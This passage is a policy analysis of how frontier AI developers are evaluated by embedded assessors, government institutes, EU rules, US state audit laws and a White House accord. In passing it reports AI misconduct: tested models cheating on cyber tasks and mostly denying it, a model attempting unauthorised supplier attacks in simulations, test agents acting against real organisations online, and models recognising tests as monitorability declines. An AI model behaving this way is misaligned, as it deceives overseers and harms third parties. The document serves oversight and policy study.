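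*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms on which Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Each report will also list the questions Apollo could not answer.

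Information from employees falls under a separate rule. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team cut short a safety test to meet a launch date. Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word. It must verify the claim independently, perhaps from the test logs, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

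This rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But it gives OpenAI considerable control over evidence that exists only in people's memories. Readers who learn that OpenAI declined an attestation will also want to know what it was about, and Apollo may find that hard to explain without disclosing what the employee said.

METR's first assignment covers one training process, OpenAI's largest use so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitoring may have missed. It can sample saved versions of the model, records of what the model did in training and testing, and OpenAI's monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within that process and the agreed access. OpenAI has also reached a preliminary agreement with METR for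 a second assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitoring. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments.

Transluce's assignment is the shortest of those whose length is known. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, starting in early December, to review how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Transluce will see a handful of models and their raw written reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases.

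Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a place to work. OpenAI must approve the staff that Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the visit, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. GovAI recommends a presumption in the evaluator's favour, but these terms don't include one. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

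At least one of the models in Transluce's evaluation is for internal use only, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about such models. This is a serious restriction because one of the main reasons for working inside the company was to examine models the public never sees. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. A public body that wants to know about the internal models could therefore ask the committee what it read and what it did in response, though the committee may not answer.

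Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models and will use its own software to analyse OpenAI's models during training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, and also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a regulator shouldn't count this work as an outside check, because it is closer to technical help.

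The table sets the two OpenAI agreements with the most detailed public terms beside the proposals from September and Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

| Term | What the Forum and GovAI asked for | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Continuous | Four months | Six weeks | Ongoing, if Anthropic keeps to Amodei's commitment |
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff who do similar risk work | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk teams |
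| Redaction | Narrow and time-limited | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Narrow categories set in advance; any non-public information in the November assessment |
| Further limits on publishing | None | Employees' remarks need an attestation or independent proof | No results about internal-only models | No veto for Anthropic |
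| Comment on what is missing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The redaction rules matter most to readers outside the company. "Non-public information" describes nearly everything an embedded evaluator goes in to see, so a company that fully used its right to redact it could remove almost everything except the conclusions. All three agreements let evaluators tell the public that something important is missing. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and regards it as an essential part of its agreement. It is also the provision a public body can use most easily, because a legislator who reads that OpenAI withheld the evidence for a particular conclusion can ask for that evidence at the next hearing.

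### The gap between the pledge and the pilot

Critics objected within two days that OpenAI was offering much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Even Apollo can speak freely only with employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

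Von Arx also complained that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging system OpenAI's staff use. An evaluator without Slack who could discuss work only with approved colleagues would have less access than an employee. Von Arx said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots because employees tell them what they are missing.

The approved list could also discourage the employees on it from raising serious worries. If Apollo reports something that it could have learned from only a few people, OpenAI will probably be able to tell who disclosed it. The employees who know most about a problem may also not be on the list.

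There is a strong case for giving evaluators access to a company's Slack, but not to all of it. Staff use Slack for frank arguments that never reach a formal document, and someone checking a launch decision would want to read those. Staff also use it to discuss customers, colleagues' health and unrelated secrets. A company could open the channels where staff discuss safety tests and keep the rest closed. GovAI's paper lists messaging channels among the ways evaluators could gather information.

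OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expected to deepen these relationships and to share what it learned. The company said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the list and can seek formal statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

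The industry had no settled standard, as OpenAI said, but by November OpenAI had the Forum's letter, GovAI's paper and Apollo's principles to work from. Altman's promise also set a standard. Transluce, which accepted the terms, says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access.

Mowshowitz was pleased that the pilot was happening at all, voluntarily and with credible partners, but thought it plainly fell short of Altman's September pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz found plausible, but did not mention the pledge. A pilot can reasonably start small, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027, when the pledge will be easier to judge.

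### The dispute over Apollo's access

By early December, Apollo was complaining publicly. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said the company was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence a decision while talks continued. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said OpenAI had "walked the walk" on safety.

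Apollo had earlier said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It went ahead anyway, then complained in December that it had received less than those terms promised.

The argument depends largely on what Chen meant by "initial". If OpenAI plans to start with a small part of one model's training and widen the access within weeks, Apollo may still be able to finish its work. But OpenAI announced in November that the first stage would include access to test results, monitoring systems and several kinds of model. Access to one part of one model's training would be narrower than that, although OpenAI had promised only "selected" models and "relevant" data, which left it some discretion over what to share. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has broken the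 detailed agreement without seeing it.

Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access on offer "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". This seems right if Meinke's description of the access is accurate. Evaluators who saw part of one model's training could find an incentive to subvert, which would falsify the first of Apollo's four claims, but they could not show that the rest of the training was sound. They would also learn little about what models did when OpenAI's staff used them, which is the subject of the third claim.

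Outsiders could follow this dispute only because OpenAI and Apollo had published the claims and described much of the promised access, and because Apollo was free to discuss the limits on that access. Speaking up was still risky for Apollo, because it needs OpenAI's cooperation for the rest of the four months and Chen's reply shows that OpenAI did not welcome the publicity. A smaller evaluator, or one that depended on OpenAI for income, might have kept quiet.

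The outcome also matters to the debate over regulation. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted oversight led by public authorities, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting organisations such as Apollo. This can work only if those organisations have enough access to discover problems, and OpenAI currently decides how much they get.

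## What can governments test or demand for themselves?

OpenAI can limit what Apollo sees because Apollo works at OpenAI's invitation. Governments can have a stronger position. Britain and the United States run their own tests on models that companies agree to supply, and the European Union has passed a law that requires companies to hand over documents and allow their models to be examined. Voluntary testing has already produced many public findings, while the EU's legal powers are only a few months old.

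### Testing by agreement

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team dedicated to AI safety and security research. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to hand over a model. Instead, it has "voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and a partnership with Microsoft announced in May 2026. AISI says it studied more than 30 advanced systems in about its first two years.

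AISI tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and how well companies' safeguards hold up. It has also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and looked for weaknesses in the monitors that AI companies run on their internal systems. It publishes many of its results and some of its testing software.

In February 2026 AISI and the government's Future of Work Unit reported a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity on common workplace tasks. A labour ministry that doubted OpenAI's estimate of the time its AI saves could run a larger study of this kind without OpenAI's records, but it would learn only about the workers it recruited, not OpenAI's users.

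The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said it had renegotiated the older ones to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, which suggests that a new administration can change what these agreements are for.

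NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre has done more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently give the centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Because these arrangements are voluntary, a company could decline to supply a particular model, supply it only a few days before launch, or supply it with the safeguards still on. NIST's announcement mentions no penalty for doing so, and state disclosure laws such as California's don't give the federal centre a right to test. A company that refused would risk bad publicity and perhaps tougher legislation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the White House was considering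 a system of clearance for new models before release, a prospect that would have given companies more reason to cooperate.

### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 AISI published its findings on two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It had tested them on Zero Energy, its hardest "cyber range", a simulated computer network that a model can attack without harming anyone. The findings show what a government can establish for itself when a company cooperates.

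AISI's staff planted a weakness for models to find in each of its earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes Zero Energy as a business network whose designers had considered likely threats and had the security design reviewed. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. A model succeeded if it broke into the network without human help.

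| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost in model usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI said the models had formed hypotheses, run experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

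In April, AISI had reported the first success on a much easier range, a small and weakly defended network called The Last Ones, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The two ranges are too different to calculate a rate of progress from these results. AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so a minister cannot tell from the results whether OpenAI is ahead of its rivals.

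Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence about this network. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be less than 5%, assuming the runs were independent. The evidence about other networks is much weaker, since all 12 runs attacked the same one. It would also help to know why any of GPT-6 Astra's runs failed to finish. Leaving out runs stopped by a computer fault would not matter, but leaving out runs in which the model got stuck would make it look more reliable than it was.

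AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also sets out conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. OpenAI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same performance. Nobody was defending the network. Because of a setup error, the models started with more access than AISI had intended, so the results don't show that either model would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

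### Does the test confirm OpenAI's own rating?

OpenAI had already given both models its highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical". OpenAI's *Safety overview* called GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach that level. AISI said its results supported the rating for both models.

Under OpenAI's definition, a model meets the threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is a single simulated network, so results on it are better evidence for the second criterion than the first. AISI's findings support the claim that the models meet the threshold, but do not prove it.

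AISI was also checking an unfavourable rating. OpenAI had given its own models the worst possible score, which it would hardly have done if it had wanted to hide something. Government testing would be more valuable when a company rates a model as safe and the government's test suggests otherwise. AISI's result does show that it could catch such a mistake in cybersecurity, provided the company gave it the model.

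The test does not cover the claim that mattered most to OpenAI's decision to release the models, that its strengthened safeguards would prevent misuse. AISI measured the models' full ability by testing them without those safeguards, so the results are not evidence of how well the safeguards work. A public body would need to test the safeguards separately.

AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, after four days, according to Constantin. OpenAI launched the model within days, and AISI published its results about two weeks later. British officials could have known the results before the launch, but they had no power to delay it.

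### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Commission does this work through its AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical and safety documentation that the Act requires companies to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* page explains that each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the company must supply and the deadline.

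Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a company can face a fine if it ignores a request or gives incomplete or misleading information. This is the main difference from METR's requests at Anthropic, which the company could refuse individually. If the Commission needed the number to assess compliance, it could ask OpenAI how many times the company ran a safety test before publishing the result, and could fine it for a false answer.

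Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can do this to check whether a company is complying when the company's documents are not enough to establish that, or to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access to the model and its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

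The Act also sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, which gives outside scientists with worrying evidence a route to the regulator that doesn't go through the company. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't oblige the office to act. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company on its behalf, but it has to give good reasons.

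The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out stronger rules on access than the Act's brief reference to source code suggests. The Commission may ask for a model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. It may also ask for every level of access that the company's employees have. It can therefore demand the "employee-like access" that Altman promised, and set a deadline for it.

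The Commission can also require a company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which protects against the company learning their test questions. Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to have the same protection, but an auditor working under a private contract would have to negotiate for it.

When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider the expert's ownership, management and funding, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This is broader than the question in AEF-1, which covered only current employment. But Apollo, METR and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI, so the organisations with the most experience inside AI companies may look the least independent. The rule does not ban experts with such contracts. Companies may object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

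Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file, under strict conditions. These steps are fair to the company but slow. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, or longer if it takes certain investigative steps during that time.

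Even before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order a company to keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs some initial evidence that the company has broken the Act, so it might be unable to use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

### The Code of Practice

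The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. They also commit to giving enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of these models after release. This includes access to versions with the fewest safeguards and, where available, to the model's written reasoning.

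The commitment to outside testing has two exceptions. A company can skip the testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception could matter a great deal while so few organisations are qualified. The company runs the search, so a regulator should ask whom it approached and on what terms. Otherwise, a company could offer access on terms that no serious evaluator would accept, and then claim the exception.

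Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. It still has to obey the Act, but it can choose other ways to show that it does. The Commission's power to request documents matters more for companies that have not signed, because the Commission cannot hold them to the Code's commitments on evaluators.

### Has the EU used these powers?

The Commission's power to evaluate models has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Its powers to request documents and impose fines began on the same date, and the detailed rules on access came into force about a week later. No evaluation, panel alert or fine under these articles appears to have become public by early December, but the Commission may have requested documents without announcing it.

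Four months is a short time for a new regulator. A power can also influence companies before anyone uses it, because a company that knows the Commission may ask for its test records has a reason to keep them properly. But nobody will know how well the power works until the Commission has demanded a model's weights and a company has either supplied them or gone to court.

The Act may also not cover Model 2, because it mainly concerns models that companies put on the EU market and Anthropic keeps Model 2 for internal use. The Commission could probably ask about internal testing when it bears on a product sold in Europe, and Article 92 explicitly allows the AI Office to discuss internal testing and safeguards with a company before requesting access. It is much less certain whether the Commission could demand access to a model that never leaves the company.

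### Staff and money

A government needs people who can design hard tests and recognise bad ones. AISI recruited senior staff from Google DeepMind and Oxford in its early months, and had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. But leading AI companies want the same people and can pay them far more than a civil service can. OpenAI doubts that the US government has the expertise. Zero Energy is good evidence that a government can acquire it, at least in cybersecurity, although AISI needed a private firm to help build the range.

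Twelve runs on the range would cost about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run, but the range took five months to build, and two models beat it the first time AISI used it. AISI will need a harder test to find the upper limit of what such models can do. A government with fewer staff could well spend its whole budget on tests that are too easy by the time they are ready.

Budgets also affect the findings. AISI has shown that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured ability. An agent may therefore fail a test only because the testers stopped it too early. Before relying on a reassuring result, a public body should ask how much computing the testers allowed.

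Testing dangerous abilities carries risks. On 28 July 2026 AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, so for about two months one of the few governments able to run such tests was not running the most dangerous ones. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes.

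### Goodwill and secrecy

Even the US government has had to negotiate for access. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, and Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that the White House was still in talks over it. The National Security Agency and CAISI had the model, but CISA, which helps defend civilian networks, did not. OpenAI was meanwhile offering a competing product to federal, state and foreign government offices. Officials who want a company's best model for their own work may be reluctant to publish a finding that embarrasses the company.

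The UK's record gives some reassurance that a government can publish unfavourable findings without losing access to a company's models. In July AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks and reported that all five had cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI still supplied GPT-6.2 Astra for testing in November.

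But outsiders can see only the unwelcome findings that AISI published, not whether it softened its wording, chose a less awkward test or dropped a report to avoid a quarrel. Readers of companies' own reports have the same problem, though AISI has less to gain from hiding a result because it doesn't sell the models.

Secrecy is a larger problem in the United States. CAISI's announcement of more than 40 evaluations did not list the models or the results. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since details of how a model attacks a network could help attackers. But the announcement does not commit the centre to telling Congress what it finds, and members cannot ask useful questions about tests they don't know exist. The EU has not solved this either, since the July regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish evaluation results.

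The Commission has more control than METR had over a company's confidentiality claims. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can require the company to justify each claim, supply a version of the material with the secrets removed, and briefly describe what was removed. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It can also disclose material over the company's objection when there is an overriding interest in disclosure. These rules cover only evidence for such proceedings, and the Commission must otherwise protect business secrets.

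As a simple reform, every government testing body could publish a list of the models it has tested, with the date and general subject of each test, the access it requested and any access the company refused. The list would reveal little that could help an attacker. Legislators could then see which tests had produced no public result and ask for a confidential briefing on them.

### What a government test can establish

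Frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, so their behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use. The technical report behind that work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), draws on AISI's pre-release testing. It found that many of the properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

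AISI could study this trend only because several companies kept supplying it with new models before release. The Commission could in principle demand similar access to models sold in Europe, but it would need legal grounds each time and staff or experts who knew what to look for. For now, Britain has more experienced testers than the EU but weaker legal powers, so its ministers still have to ask Anthropic what the company's internal models can do.

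## What do audit laws and pledges oblige companies to do?

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California and New York require companies to disclose how they manage the largest risks, but companies write these disclosures themselves, so the states don't know whether they are true. Illinois will also require the biggest companies to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The federal government has no comparable law, only a voluntary accord in which six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026.

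### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

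*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the company approaches ten subjects, including when it would consider a model dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from internal use. When the company releases a new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part in them. It can include these summaries in a system card.

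"Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A labour ministry therefore cannot use the law to check OpenAI's estimate of how much time its AI saves.

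One of the framework's ten subjects is the use of third parties to assess risks, but a company only has to describe its approach. It could apparently comply by explaining that it seldom uses them. If its framework promises outside testing, skipping the test breaks the law, which gives companies a reason to promise little. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. SB 53 lets a large developer weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

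New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of California's definitions and duties. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. The office can write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. These powers could make the law more useful over time, but they do not mention audits, so the office could probably require fuller self-reports more easily than outside checks.

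| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
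| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

The reporting deadlines apply to a short list of incidents. A company must report a theft of model weights or a loss of control only if someone is injured or killed. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and any case in which a model deceives the company to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic would probably not have had to report its eleven months without bioweapon filters on its contractor platforms, because the list does not include safeguard failures that hurt no one.

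The laws require less disclosure about models that stay inside a company. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, so Anthropic need not publish one for Model 2. It must still send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the company can set a different schedule if it is reasonable, whereas in New York the office must agree to the change. Both states keep these summaries confidential. California's officials may therefore know things about Model 2 that residents cannot find out, though their information comes from a summary that Anthropic wrote.

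### Penalties for false statements

Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. This makes their self-reports somewhat more trustworthy. But the ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and only the attorney general can sue.

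A regulator would struggle to challenge many doubtful statements under this rule. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2, while one of its main private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Such measurements are so uncertain that an attorney general could hardly prove the statement false, let alone unreasonable. The attorney general would also need to learn of the private figure, and neither law sets up inspections that would reveal it.

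The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large company, while EU fines can reach 3% of turnover.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires an annual audit, which sets it apart from the California and New York laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Many of its other duties come from those two laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

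The auditor will mainly verify that the company did what it promised. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit covers compliance with one section of the law, which requires companies to follow a framework, publish transparency reports and send summaries about internal use to the state. Each company writes its own framework, so one with modest promises could pass easily.

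The audit could go further than that, because the same section bans false statements about catastrophic risk. To check compliance with the ban, an auditor would have to compare at least some published claims with the evidence behind them. For example, the auditor might check whether a reassuring test score was the only one or the best of twenty. Companies may argue for a narrower reading, and nobody will know which reading prevails until the first audits. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so auditors do not have to check whether the company reported every incident.

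The company chooses the auditor, who must have demonstrated competence and experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have long had such standards, but the AI Evaluator Forum published its minimum conditions for evaluators only in December 2025. The law does not appoint anyone to write a standard or license auditors. Evaluators and companies have about a year to agree on a standard, and if they fail, each auditor will have to interpret the requirement itself.

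Auditors can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require auditors to read the materials on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make theft harder, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a disputed finding a year later. The law doesn't mention running the model or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but the word "materials" does not clearly cover interviews.

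The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, list the auditors and any conflicts of interest, and explain the auditors' methods and what kind of information they reviewed. The law does not require the report to list what the auditors asked for but didn't get, although METR, Apollo and Transluce can all disclose this information under their private agreements.

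Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, but it must describe and justify what it removed. If officials ask to see the report, the company can still show them a redacted version. Legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some unredacted copies, because the law exempts any that officials hold from freedom of information requests, but it doesn't oblige the company to supply one.

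The Illinois law's worst weakness is probably that state officials may see no more of an AI audit than any member of the public. By contrast, the FDA sees data on individual patients in the main trials of a new drug. Illinois already trusts the same state officials with confidential incident reports and summaries about internal use, so it could trust them with a full audit report. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that the public body overseeing auditors receive the full report and record, including confidential information.

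The law also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A large developer must hire an auditor each year from 2028, but the 30 days for publication begin only when the developer receives the report. The first reports might not appear until 2029, and they could describe models that the developer has already replaced.

A company that refused to have an audit at all would face a fine of up to $1 million the first time. An audit at level 2 of Brundage and colleagues' scale would cost at least that much, so paying the fine once could be cheaper. Refusing again could cost $3 million, and any refusal would look bad to customers and investors.

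### The White House accord

Illinois will let companies comply by following federal rules instead, if its emergency agency judges those rules at least substantially equivalent and they require independent audits. No such federal rules exist. The closest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Despite its title, the accord covers today's frontier models, since Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

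The signatories made four commitments:

1. Internal controls will monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. Companies will also ensure that models don't hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
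4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of these people and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The external audit is more ambitious than Illinois's in one respect, because the auditor would assess whether the controls work, not just whether the company followed its own rules. But nobody can enforce it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

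The accord originally had no deadlines. In October Trump announced an AI task force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. On 3 December the leaders of the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still described the accord as nonbinding. Stan lists what each company has promised.

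| Promised by | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

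A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published commitments also don't specify what an auditor may see, who qualifies as an auditor or whether the results will be public. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. Until those standards exist, an auditor could usefully spend January learning how the company works, but could not judge whether its controls meet them.

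These terms are so loose that very different arrangements can count. OpenAI already counts its pilot with embedded assessors, despite Apollo's complaints about access. A legislator who hears in January that all six companies have hired auditors should ask each company for the contract, or at least the terms on access and publication.

State law may give the accord a little force. California forbids companies from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and falsely announcing that an auditor had approved a company's controls would probably violate that rule. But a company would face no penalty for missing the deadline if it admitted doing so.

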